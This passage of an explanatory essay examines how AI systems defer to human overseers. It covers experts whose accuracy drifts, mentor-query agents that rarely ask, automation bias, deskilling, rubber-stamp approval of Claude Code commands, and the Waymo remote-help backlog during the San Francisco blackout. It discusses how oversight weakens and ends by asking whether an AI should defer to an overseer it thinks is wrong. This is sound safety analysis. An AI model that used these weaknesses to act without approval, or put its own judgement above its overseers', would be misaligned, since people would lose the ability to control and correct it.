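For photographs, Mou and colleagues copied the accuracy curves of three of the eighteen crowdworkers. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply, another had a temporary lapse, and the third declined more gradually in the second half. For chest X-rays, they followed a pattern that Vosshenrich and colleagues (2021) found in 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists. The trainees' drafts differed more from the final reports as the day went on, with some recovery around midday, which was weaker towards the end of the week. For hate speech, Mou and colleagues invented three curves for sequences of ten tweets.

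The X-ray results are reported as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen image with a given finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Task and simulated expert | Ordinary deferral | Separate score for each step | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, sharp late decline | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Photographs, temporary lapse | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
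| Photographs, gradual decline | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| X-rays, general radiology (AUROC) | 0.792 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| X-rays, emergency department (AUROC) | 0.774 | 0.807 | 0.806 |
| Tweets, steady decline | 90.7% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Tweets, warm-up then fatigue | 91.1% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| Tweets, improvement with practice | 93.0% | 93.4% | 93.9% |

Both versions beat ordinary deferral every time, but the experts drifted more than most people do. This is clearest in the X-ray case. When Mou and colleagues scaled the trainees' pattern to the accuracy of real radiologists, the drift was too small to change the deferral decisions over the week, so they amplified it until the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%. They call the result a stress test.

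They also replayed the three crowdworkers' real answers. The recurrent network beat ordinary deferral by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the last gain could be due to chance. This shows that the method can cope with people who find some images harder than others. But the accuracy curves used in training came from the same 200 answers per person, so the replay cannot show how well the system would follow these people in a new session.

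### Late, noisy and missing feedback

The recurrent network could be using both what it learned in training about how the expert's performance usually changes over the day and fresh evidence of how the expert is doing now. To separate the two, Mou and colleagues withheld all feedback during the photograph test. The network lost only 0.36 points for the worker with the sharp decline and less than 0.05 for the other two, so most of its advantage came from having learned in training when each worker usually gets worse.

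For the worker with the sharp decline, they then degraded the feedback instead of removing it. Reversing 30% of the results at random reduced the benefit of feedback from 0.36 points to 0.27, and revealing only a quarter of them reduced it to 0.25. Delivering results only every ten steps reduced it most, to 0.15. Wrong or missing results partly average out, but an old result describes a person who may have changed since.

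Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the usual pattern. In one test, the expert's accuracy dropped by a further 15 points for five steps. Feedback then added 0.20 to 0.58 points, but the network's lead over ordinary deferral still shrank. For the worker with the temporary lapse, that lead fell from 2.15 points to 0.74.

In another test, the sequence ran ten steps longer than any in training, and the worker whose accuracy gradually declined was ten points less accurate than expected. The recurrent network did 1.6 points worse than ordinary deferral, while the simpler version, which just reused its last defer score, still did slightly better. A system that has learned a person's routine may therefore do badly when the routine changes.

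### Accuracy that falls with workload

The time of day is only a rough guide to tiredness, because a radiologist who has read 20 images by noon is probably fresher than one who has read 100. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, make accuracy depend on workload, ρ, the number of cases the system has sent to the expert so far. Cases that the AI handles do not count. After a short warm-up, accuracy follows an S-shaped decline:

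*accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(ρ − m)))*

Here *m* is the workload at which the decline is half complete, and *k* sets how steep the decline is. With a peak of 100%, a floor of 70%, an *m* of 40 and a *k* of 0.1, the expert's accuracy is about 96% after 20 cases, 85% after 40 and 74% after 60.

Under this model, sending an easy case now leaves the expert slightly worse at a hard one later. Zhang and colleagues therefore train the system to plan over a whole session, within limits on the share of cases it may send. They compared it with four existing methods on four sets of images, again with simulated experts. The system's accuracy, averaged over every share of cases the AI might keep, was 3.0 points higher than the best existing method's on one set and 0.9 to 1.5 points higher on the others.

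The lead grew to 4.2 points when the expert's accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 steps. When the expert's accuracy stayed above 80% throughout, dividing the cases between the expert and the AI did no better than leaving them all to either one.

Once trained, this system needs only a count of the cases it has sent, not feedback on whether the expert was right. That works as long as people tire roughly as the curves predict. Zhang and colleagues made one check against human data, using a published curve in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive mammograms. Their system still outperformed the systems it was compared with when the simulated expert followed this curve. But they treat every case as equally tiring, allow no recovery within a session, and acknowledge that individuals may tire differently.

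### Keeping track of experts it rarely asks

A system might be able to track an expert's reliability without consulting the expert often if it has other evidence. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies forecasting, where a method that works in ordinary conditions may fail when conditions shift. On each round, the system issues its own forecast or requests one from an expert. It sees an expert's forecast only if it requests it, but it always learns the true outcome afterwards.

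The system starts with an archive of every expert's past forecasts and the outcomes, from which it learns which changes affect all the experts together and which affect only one. Consulting one expert then also gives it information about the others. If two experts' forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, seeing one reduces the variance in what the system expects from the other by 64% (0.8 squared).

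On weather data from Delhi, the system consulted an expert in only eight of 472 rounds and still had a lower total cost than eight other methods, though it beat the best of them by only about 1%. Montreuil and colleagues also prove that the system can do well in the long run without ever consulting an expert purely to gather information. The proof requires accurate models of the experts, as well as either an archive that distinguishes good models from bad ones or outcomes that reveal which expert is now better.

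All the experts were forecasting programs. A change that affects only one person, such as a radiologist's poor night's sleep, does not affect her patients' biopsy results. The system would have to consult her, or someone whose performance varies with hers, to detect the change.

### Mentors who get worse after the questions stop

The guarantees for Kosoy's agent and those of Plaut and colleagues require the mentor to follow one fixed policy, so they do not cover a mentor who gets worse. Cohen and Hutter deliberately avoid this kind of assumption, noting that in a changing environment, an action the mentor once took in some state may no longer be safe there. Their agent's models of the mentor can include one of an engineer who becomes less reliable over time.

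However, only her answers to queries change the weights of those models:

*weight of π now ∝ starting weight of π × the probabilities π gave to the mentor's actions on queried steps.*

As the chance of a query falls towards zero, so does the flow of evidence about the mentor.

Suppose an agent has two models of an engineer who should shut a valve whenever an alarm sounds. In the steady model, she shuts it 99% of the time. In the declining model, she shuts it 99% of the time until step 10,000 and 90% of the time after that. The agent initially considers the steady model nine times as likely as the declining one. Both models make identical predictions up to step 10,000, so the odds are still nine to one at that point, however many alarms have sounded.

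Suppose that the declining model is true, an alarm sounds at every step, and the agent asks the human at step *t* with probability 1,000/*t*², capped at 1. It asks about 63 times before step 10,000 and an average of 0.1 times after that. There is a 90% chance that it never asks again after step 10,000, in which case it continues to believe, at odds of nine to one, that the human is as reliable as ever.

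Cohen and Hutter prove only that the chance of asking approaches zero, so that chance could also fall more slowly. On average, it takes about 30 answers after the decline to shift the odds to nine to one the other way. An agent that asked on every tenth step would get those answers within about 300 steps. One that asked with probability 20/*t* at step *t* wouldn't have them until about step 46,000.

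A rise in the error rate is much harder to detect when errors are rare. If the engineer's error rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the agent needs about 3,100 answers on average to reverse the same odds, and about three of those will be errors. If one error can destroy the plant, that will probably happen before the agent has seen enough answers.

A decline in a mentor's reliability does no harm while the agent doesn't consult her. It becomes dangerous when every action the agent could take itself might end in disaster, because the agent then hands control to her even if it knows she has become less reliable. Tracking her reliability better would improve only the requests for help that the agent makes in other situations.

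An agent can detect a recurring decline in reliability more easily than a new one. If the engineer tires every evening, the agent can observe many evenings while it still asks the engineer often, and designers can let it see the clock and the staff rota. If a lasting decline begins years later, or a different engineer takes over unannounced, the agent has no earlier examples to learn from.

A system can also miss an overseer's recovery. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that has stopped deferring to a tired expert gets no feedback showing that she has improved, and they suggest deferring occasionally to gather it. A mentor design could likewise schedule occasional questions, ideally on practice cases where a mistake does no damage.

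### Who checks the expert's answers?

A system that adjusts to changes in an expert's reliability needs someone to establish later whether the expert was right. Mou and colleagues' network needs this information for training and as feedback during use. Zhang and colleagues' system needs known answers during training, and fitting its curves to a real person requires first measuring that person's accuracy at different workloads. In forecasting, no one has to check the expert's answer separately because the outcome becomes known in time.

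A biopsy may show whether a radiologist read a scan correctly, but only weeks later. That is too late to reveal that she is tired today, though many such results can show at what hour she usually starts to make mistakes. By contrast, it may never become clear whether an engineer was right to leave a valve shut. A year of the engineer's decisions could show an agent that they had changed, but not whether they had become worse.

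## How does being asked for help change the human?

How often an AI asks for help, which cases it passes on and how it words the request can all affect how well a person answers. Other changes in the person would happen without the AI, such as a mentor tiring every afternoon.

Most designs don't account for how being asked for help changes the human. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, point out that most earlier work on deferral assumes people behave the same way in a team with an AI as they do alone. Kosoy assumes something similar by treating the mentor's policy as fixed, as do Plaut and colleagues. If the agent's questions change the mentor, her policy depends partly on when the agent asks.

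Learning to defer has the same problem. Suppose a model is right on 80% of a certain type of image and a radiologist on 85%, but her accuracy falls to 78% after the software takes over the other images she used to read. If the system still relies on the old figure, it will keep deferring to her and do worse than the model alone, but if it measures her accuracy again, it will stop deferring and give her even less practice.

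### When the AI asks too often

Claude Code is a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs code on a user's computer. For a long time, it asked the user by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reported that users accept 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reported 97%. Anthropic gives no sample size for either figure, so the difference may not be a trend.

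A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless.

In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed an obviously dangerous command. Only the text of the request had changed, so approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check based on another AI model blocked 89% of the same commands.

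The testers rejected only six of the 116 commands that the automated check let through. Adding their review to the check would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual, but they were not working on their own code and had little to lose. Ordinary tiredness could explain part of the decline during a session. Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default, and no independent group has reported repeating the experiment.

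People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience with it. According to the technology news site The Decoder, an Anthropic study found that new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, on about 9% of its steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which beginners check each step in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the program work and step in when something goes wrong.

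Some of the change may come from people adjusting the settings to their taste, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Even if the new strategy works well for ordinary coding, it is a poor substitute for approval when one command could do irreversible damage before anyone interrupts.

These findings apply most directly to designs in which a person approves what the AI proposes. Cohen and Hutter's mentor has to choose the action herself. But after giving the same answer two hundred times, she may give it again without reading the question closely. Designers might also show her the agent's suggested action to save time, and she would then be approving proposals too.

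On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. When the check blocks an action, Claude Code now usually looks for a safer alternative or asks the user directly. It returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This spares users most routine requests, but the requests that remain are rarer and more unusual.

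### When it hardly ever asks

A person who rarely does a task may get worse at it. The best-known evidence that AI can cause this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. Doctors then worked with it on some days and without it on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without the software in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence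 interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Something other than the software may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from the waiting list. The number of examinations, including those done with the software, rose from 795 to 1,382. Hurried doctors or patients with fewer adenomas could produce the same drop. It remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The two clinics with the highest initial rates also had the largest drops, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance.

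Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% originally, though the difference was not statistically significant. A loss of skill could explain the lower figure, but so could busier clinics.

Lack of practice is an unlikely cause, because the doctors still did 648 examinations without the software in the second period, only 18% fewer than in the first. If the decline was real, it probably came from a change in how they searched. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who come to rely on AI become less motivated and focused when working without it.

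In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and focus more on other parts, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. That is a reasonable defence of AI in a clinic, but it applies less well to mentor designs, because the agent calls on its mentor for exactly those skills. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and colleagues describe their own work as "hypothesis-generating".

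*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. A later Norwegian trial found no significant loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 mm across.

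| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the decline there may be temporary.

The Norwegian trial could also have missed a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. They found no more growths with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss. Most doctors also did dozens of examinations in the last phase, enough to get back into practice, while a mentor who hears from an agent once a year would not have that opportunity.

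### How the request is worded

Bondi and colleagues tested whether the message that comes with a deferred case affects how well people handle it. They asked 198 people recruited online to judge whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each person saw 80 images on which an AI had deferred, chosen so that the AI's guess was right for half of them. With each image, the person learned that the AI had deferred, saw the AI's guess, or received both pieces of information or neither.

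People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people expected a difficult image and concentrated harder. Seeing the AI's guess reduced average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. People who saw a wrong guess and weren't told that the AI had deferred were right only 41.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

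A newer study with clinicians was less encouraging. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with severe breathing problems. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and each disease had its own treatment. An AI rated how likely each disease was. For one group of clinicians, the system hid the ratings it had identified as potentially harmful and displayed "the model defers to you" instead.

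The table covers only the diagnoses with potentially harmful ratings, of which about 89% were wrong.

| | No AI | Ratings shown | Ratings hidden, with message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the ratings prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed about as many needed ones as when they saw the ratings. The increase in missed treatments compared with working without AI was statistically significant, but the drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. All the clinicians did their cases without AI first, so the order may have affected the results.

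Before they started, clinicians who would see the deferral message had to confirm that a deferral did not mean the patient was free of the disease. Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some still took a deferral to mean no disease, or that diseases with visible ratings came to mind more easily. This may explain the difference from the wildlife study, in which each image called for only one judgement. Among the 78 clinicians who had used decision-support software before, missed treatments rose by only 2 percentage points, compared with 13 for the others. Experience with such software may help, but the study was too small to test this, and the two groups differed in age and profession.

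Effects this large could reverse a decision about whether the model or the clinician should answer. If a model misses 36% of the patients who need a treatment and clinicians working alone miss 31%, a system designed to miss as few as possible would defer to the clinicians. But if the clinicians miss 42% once they see the message, deferring leads to six more missed treatments per 100 patients who need one than using the model's answer.

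Designers of a pessimistic agent would have to decide whether to tell the mentor why the agent is asking for help. An engineer who learns that the agent can't rule out a disaster may check her instruments more carefully. She may also hesitate to act, much as the clinicians left more patients untreated, and that could be fatal if a valve has to be shut within a minute.

### Few questions and strange cases

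Human time is expensive, so researchers usually count it as a success when an agent asks for help less and less often. The agents designed by Cohen and Hutter and by Plaut and colleagues do this in the long run.

Suppose an agent acts once a minute and asks its mentor for help at step *t* with probability 20/*t*. After a year, the mentor waits an average of 19 days for the next question, and after ten years, about six months.

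The cases also become stranger, because Plaut and colleagues' agent has less and less need to ask about familiar situations.

Cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too. Volunteers who had labelled the wildlife photographs earlier were individually right 96.1% of the time, but participants in Bondi and colleagues' experiment were right on only 58.4% of the deferred images when shown no message. This gap exaggerates the difference in difficulty, because the participants were different people and the researchers had deliberately included many images that the AI got wrong. But within the experiment, people were right on about 66% of the images the AI got right and only about 51% of those it got wrong.

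A mentor who is asked for help less often may be most out of practice when she faces her hardest questions. She also has fewer chances to make a mistake, so the overall effect depends on which questions carry the most risk.

Suppose a plant engineer answers 99 routine questions a year from an AI agent, each with a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, and handles one emergency with a 1% risk. Her total risk for the year is about 1.01%. If the agent learns to handle the routine questions perfectly, the total falls to 1%. But if the lack of practice doubles her risk in the emergency, the total rises to 2%. If most of the risk came from the routine questions instead, removing them would make the plant safer even if she lost some skill.

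Plaut and colleagues' guarantee for irreversible environments compares the agent with a mentor who acts alone at every step. A real person who did that would stay in practice, but she might not if she only answered the agent's occasional questions. The theorem assumes she is equally skilled in both roles, so it doesn't apply if her skill depends on how often the agent asks.

Cohen and Hutter's theorems can allow for a mentor whose skill declines, but they then guarantee only that the agent does at least as well as a mentor who is out of practice.

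Ebtekar and Cohen's agent would keep its mentors in practice for longer, because it regularly hands over control for long stretches, but this takes far more of their time. Mentors can also practice elsewhere, so an engineer who runs a similar plant by hand for the rest of the week, or trains on test cases, is less likely to lose her skill when the agent stops asking for help.

### Do rare requests get more attention?

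People may take a request more seriously when it is unusual. Anthropic's data offer some support for this, since Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Plans probably come up less often than permission requests and cover more of the work, so users have more reason to read them.

However, people may reject a plan just because they want the work done differently, so a rejection doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step. Even early in a session, when they had seen few requests, Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. When the AI deferred, clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study rated cases as slightly harder but still missed more treatments. Only the wildlife study found that people did better when they knew the AI had deferred, and its participants saw the images without long gaps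 between them.

None of these studies compared the same request at different frequencies over months. A trial could randomly assign people to receive requests from an AI hourly or monthly, and have half of each group practise the task in between. Everyone would face simulated emergencies without knowing which requests were tests. If rare requests get more attention, people who practise should do better when the AI asks monthly than when it asks hourly. If lack of practice is the bigger problem, people who get monthly requests and don't practise should do worst.

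Such a trial would be slow, because the emergencies have to stay rare. Each group would have to give about 430 answers for the trial to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% error rate from a 10% one. Over a year, that would take at least 36 people per group if each person faced one emergency a month, or about 430 if each faced only one.

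## What happens when too few humans are available to answer?

Even a well-practised mentor can't help an agent if she has no time to answer it. In Plaut and colleagues' model for avoiding catastrophe, asking for help is an action the agent can take in any round. The mentor's choice takes effect in that same round, so the agent never has to wait or finds the mentor busy with another agent.

### From a limit on queries to a workload

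Plaut and colleagues' agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps, but its total number of requests keeps growing. The table gives the main factor in their limit on requests, *T* to the power (4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is how many numbers describe each situation.

| Numbers describing a situation | Queries in a million steps | Queries in a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
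| 1 | 100,000 (10%) | 32 million (3.2%) |
| 3 | 370,000 (37%) | 230 million (23%) |
| 10 | 720,000 (72%) | 610 million (61%) |

The full limit also includes a logarithm, which is about 14 for a million steps, and several other factors. The table therefore shows how the work grows but not how much there would be.

An agent that acts once a minute takes nearly two years to complete a million steps. If it asks its mentor about 10% of them, the mentor gets a question every ten minutes on average, day and night. At five minutes an answer, this one agent creates 12 hours of work a day. It would also have to wait five minutes for each answer, a delay the theorem doesn't account for.

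Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it was running 30,000 AI agents at once on an internal platform. If each agent asked for help once a day and each answer took five minutes, answering them would take 2,500 hours a day, or about 310 people working eight hours without a break. If the agents ran all week and the people worked five days, the company would need about 440 people. If each agent asked every ten minutes instead, the number of people needed each day would rise from 310 to 45,000.

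The agents could share the answers they get. If the theorem applied to the whole group as a single agent, and each agent took a million steps, sharing would cut queries by more than 80% when one number describes each situation, but by only about 22% when ten numbers do. All 310 people would also have to follow the same fixed policy, but two engineers may well disagree about a valve.

These staffing figures assume requests arrive evenly. Suppose the 310 people work in three shifts, so about 104 are on duty at any time. If a shared computer service fails and all 30,000 agents ask what to do at once, the last agent will wait about 24 hours for an answer.

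### Choosing which cases the expert sees

The ideal rule for deferring sends the expert every case that she is more likely to get right than the model. When she can't take them all, the system should send the cases on which she improves most on the model's answer. Suppose 100 X-rays arrive in a day:

| Type of image | Number | Model is right | Radiologist is right | Errors avoided per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
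| Difficult | 15 | 60% | 90% | 0.30 |
| Moderate | 25 | 80% | 90% | 0.10 |
| Easy | 60 | 95% | 97% | 0.02 |

The model alone would make 14 errors on average, and the radiologist alone would make 5.8. If she has time for only 20 images and reads the first 20 to arrive, the total is about 12.4 errors. If the system sends her the 15 difficult images and five of the moderate ones, the total falls to 9.

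Mozannar and Sontag's penalty for using the expert's time can produce the same choice if designers set it just high enough to reduce referrals to 20. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), by Alves and colleagues, addresses the harder problem in which several experts have limited time and some errors are worse than others.

Cases usually arrive one at a time, so a system also has to keep some of the expert's time in reserve. If it reaches her limit of 20 images by noon, she can't help with a difficult one in the evening.

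A pessimistic agent gives designers little basis for ranking requests for help, because its best policy has the same worst-case value, 0, whenever it has to hand over to a human. If 50 of these agents ask one engineer for help, their scores don't show her which agent's plant is closest to an explosion.

### Experts who come and go

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* lets the set of available experts change from one case to the next. For each case, the system receives a list of the experts it can consult. It either answers or defers to one of them, then learns only whether that choice was right. It keeps a score for every possible answer and every expert, and ignores the scores of unavailable experts.

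The system usually takes the option with the highest score, but sometimes picks one at random to keep learning about the others. In the main theorem, it picks at random on 10% of rounds by the thousandth round and 1% by the millionth.

The theorem limits how much more the system can be expected to lose than the best fixed rule for deferring. Over *T* rounds, this limit grows as the 2/3 power of *T*, so going from a thousand rounds to a million raises the total limit 100-fold but cuts the limit per round to a tenth. If one available option stands out almost completely on every round, the total limit grows only as the square root of *T*. The proof assumes, roughly, that a single rule of the kind the system learns can do as well on every round as a rule chosen for that round alone.

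The guarantee compares the system with the best fixed rule, which has the same experts missing. If all the experts are away and the model gets a case wrong, the error doesn't count as a loss as long as the best rule would also have got it wrong. The theorem therefore covers how well the system uses the available experts, but not the harm from having too few.

The proof also requires that the system's decisions don't affect who is available. This holds for a doctor whose shift ends at six, but not for one who is busy because the system has just sent her fifty cases. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* mentions work by Lykouris and Weng (2024) on human review in which the delays arise within the process itself.

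The experiments covered three regimes:

- the experts' skills and availability both stay fixed;
- their availability drifts while their skills stay fixed;
- both drift.

One set of tests used 100,000 news stories in four categories. Each of three simulated experts always recognised two of the categories and guessed on the others. In the drifting regimes, each expert was available on about 70% of rounds at first, but that share then rose and fell. In the third regime, the experts' specialities also moved to different categories. The system's accuracy still rose over the run, and the experts it chose were usually right on the cases it sent them.

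These results appear as curves. The only numerical comparison with another deferral method comes from the fixed regime, in a test on degraded photographs with simulated experts made by adding errors to human labels. The system was right 65.2% of the time, compared with 61.5% for one that deferred to a random expert whenever its own confidence was below 50%. This is little evidence of how much better the method handles absent experts than a simpler one.

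If three experts are each available 70% of the time and their absences are independent, all three are away on 2.7% of rounds. The model then answers on its own, which is acceptable if a wrong answer does limited harm. But in practice absences tend to coincide, for instance at night or on public holidays, and an emergency can keep every expert busy at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.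 Waymo then suspended its service in the area.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one worker for every 43 cars. The workers don't watch the cars continuously and respond only when a car sends a request.

San Francisco's supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing in March 2026. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reported that just over 800 of the cars entered the area affected by the power cut between noon and 11 p.m. Waymo's data included 1,593 stoppages there, so some cars stopped more than once. A Waymo director testified that the cars had performed well early on, but that their requests increasingly overloaded the system as the power cut continued into the evening.

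SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's summary of the hearing, lists the consequences. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo's phone line for emergency services was also overloaded. City staff called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

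Waymo says the cars got no answer because there were too many requests, while CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the mobile network also failed and cut the cars off from their base. Neither gives the number of cars that stopped for each reason. More staff would have helped only the cars that still had a connection.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure".

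A simple model shows how quickly such a queue can form. Its rates are invented because all seven companies that Senator Edward Markey questioned refused to disclose how often humans help their cars, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Suppose 70 workers serve 3,000 cars, each answer takes a minute, and each car normally drives for an hour between requests. The cars then make about 49 requests a minute, fewer than the 70 the workers can answer.

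Now suppose 800 of the cars enter a blackout and need help after every ten minutes of driving. The queue grows until each car waits about ten and a half minutes for an answer. At any moment, about half of the 800 cars are stopped. Cars in other cities wait just as long, because they depend on the same workers. With about 120 workers on duty instead of 70, there would be hardly any queue.

The model leaves out how stationary cars get in each other's way. In a commentary on the power cut, Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Workers may have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if they handle each request separately.

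Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote staff for such failures. Extra staff could shorten the queue, but they would also have to answer well under pressure, and accuracy can fall as workload rises. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker, although nothing suggests that this worker was rushed.

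Waymo announced that it would give its cars more information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had few cars on the road. If the cars send fewer requests, the queue will be shorter, but humans will also check fewer decisions. This matters little if the workers nearly always told the cars to go, but Waymo did not say in its account how often they did. The change also addresses only a problem that Waymo has already seen. In August 2026, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the cars, by then in 15 US cities, kept meeting situations they were not prepared for.

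### What should an agent do while it waits?

Several self-driving car companies told Markey's office that when their cars can't reach anyone in time, they aim for a "minimal risk condition", which typically means pulling over. This fallback assumes that the car can do so without help. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that Waymo's cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection. CBS News reported that most did, but others stopped in junctions.

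The harm from stopping depends partly on how many agents stop. One stationary taxi is a nuisance, but hundreds can block the roads that ambulances need. A designer who tests the fallback on one car at a time will not see this problem. Koopman argues that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, when many cars would probably need help at once.

An agent could weigh the risk of waiting against the risk of acting alone. When all the risks are small, it should wait if

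*m + h × w < d.*

Here *m* is the chance that the mentor's answer leads to disaster, *h* is the risk that each minute of delay adds, *w* is the expected wait in minutes, and *d* is the risk if the agent acts now. Suppose *m* is 1%, *h* is 0.5% and *d* is 5%. If the agent expects an answer in two minutes, the total risk of waiting is 2%, so it should wait. If it expects to wait ten and a half minutes, as in the model of the power cut, the risk is about 6.3%, so it should act. The risks of waiting and acting are equal when the expected wait is eight minutes.

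An agent waiting for a human's answer should decide whether to keep waiting based on how much longer the answer will take. If the answer is a minute away, the agent should wait for it, even if it has already waited eight minutes. But a long silence often means a long queue, so designers should let the agent see how many requests are ahead of its own.

When no mentor is available, the pessimistic agent's options depend on why it asked. If it asked because the mentor might earn more reward, and its own best policy has a worst-case value above 0, it can follow that policy until the mentor is free and lose only a chance to learn. If it asked because the worst-case value was 0, every policy it could follow, including doing nothing, might end in disaster according to one of its models, so by its own assessment stopping is no safer than anything else. Designers who add a rule to stop when nobody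 answers are replacing the agent's judgement with their own, and Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem doesn't cover what follows.

Plaut and colleagues' assumption of local generalisation suggests another default, though they do not propose it. While waiting, the agent could copy what the mentor did in the most similar recorded situation. This adds a risk of at most *L* times the distance between the two situations. If *L* is 0.1 and the distance is 0.2, the extra risk is at most 2%. If each minute of delay adds 0.5%, copying is better when the wait will be longer than four minutes. But designers would need a reliable value for *L*, which the original algorithm does not require. The limit is also least useful in the most unfamiliar situations, where the distance is greatest.

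Many software agents can stop to wait for a human and usually lose only time, as when a program pauses while writing code. But a program that pauses halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave doctors without them, and a surgical robot can't leave a patient open overnight while it waits for an answer. In the earlier example of a fuel line with a 1% chance of exploding every minute, the chance of an explosion is 45% if the agent waits an hour for its mentor.

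Designers can avoid some of these situations by having the agent check that a mentor is free before it starts anything it cannot safely interrupt. The robot would begin an operation only if a surgeon had set aside the next few hours, and the records program only if an engineer was on duty until it finished. The agents could do less work, since people would have to stand by even when no question came. This check would not have helped the taxis, which were already on the road when the power failed.

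## Should an AI that knows its overseer errs still defer?

An overseer who is free to answer may still give an answer the AI expects to be wrong. A system that learns to defer handles a weak expert by sending her fewer cases. But when an overseer tries to stop or change an AI, many safety researchers want the AI to accept this even when its own calculations show that the overseer is making a mistake. They call an AI that accepts correction and shutdown corrigible.

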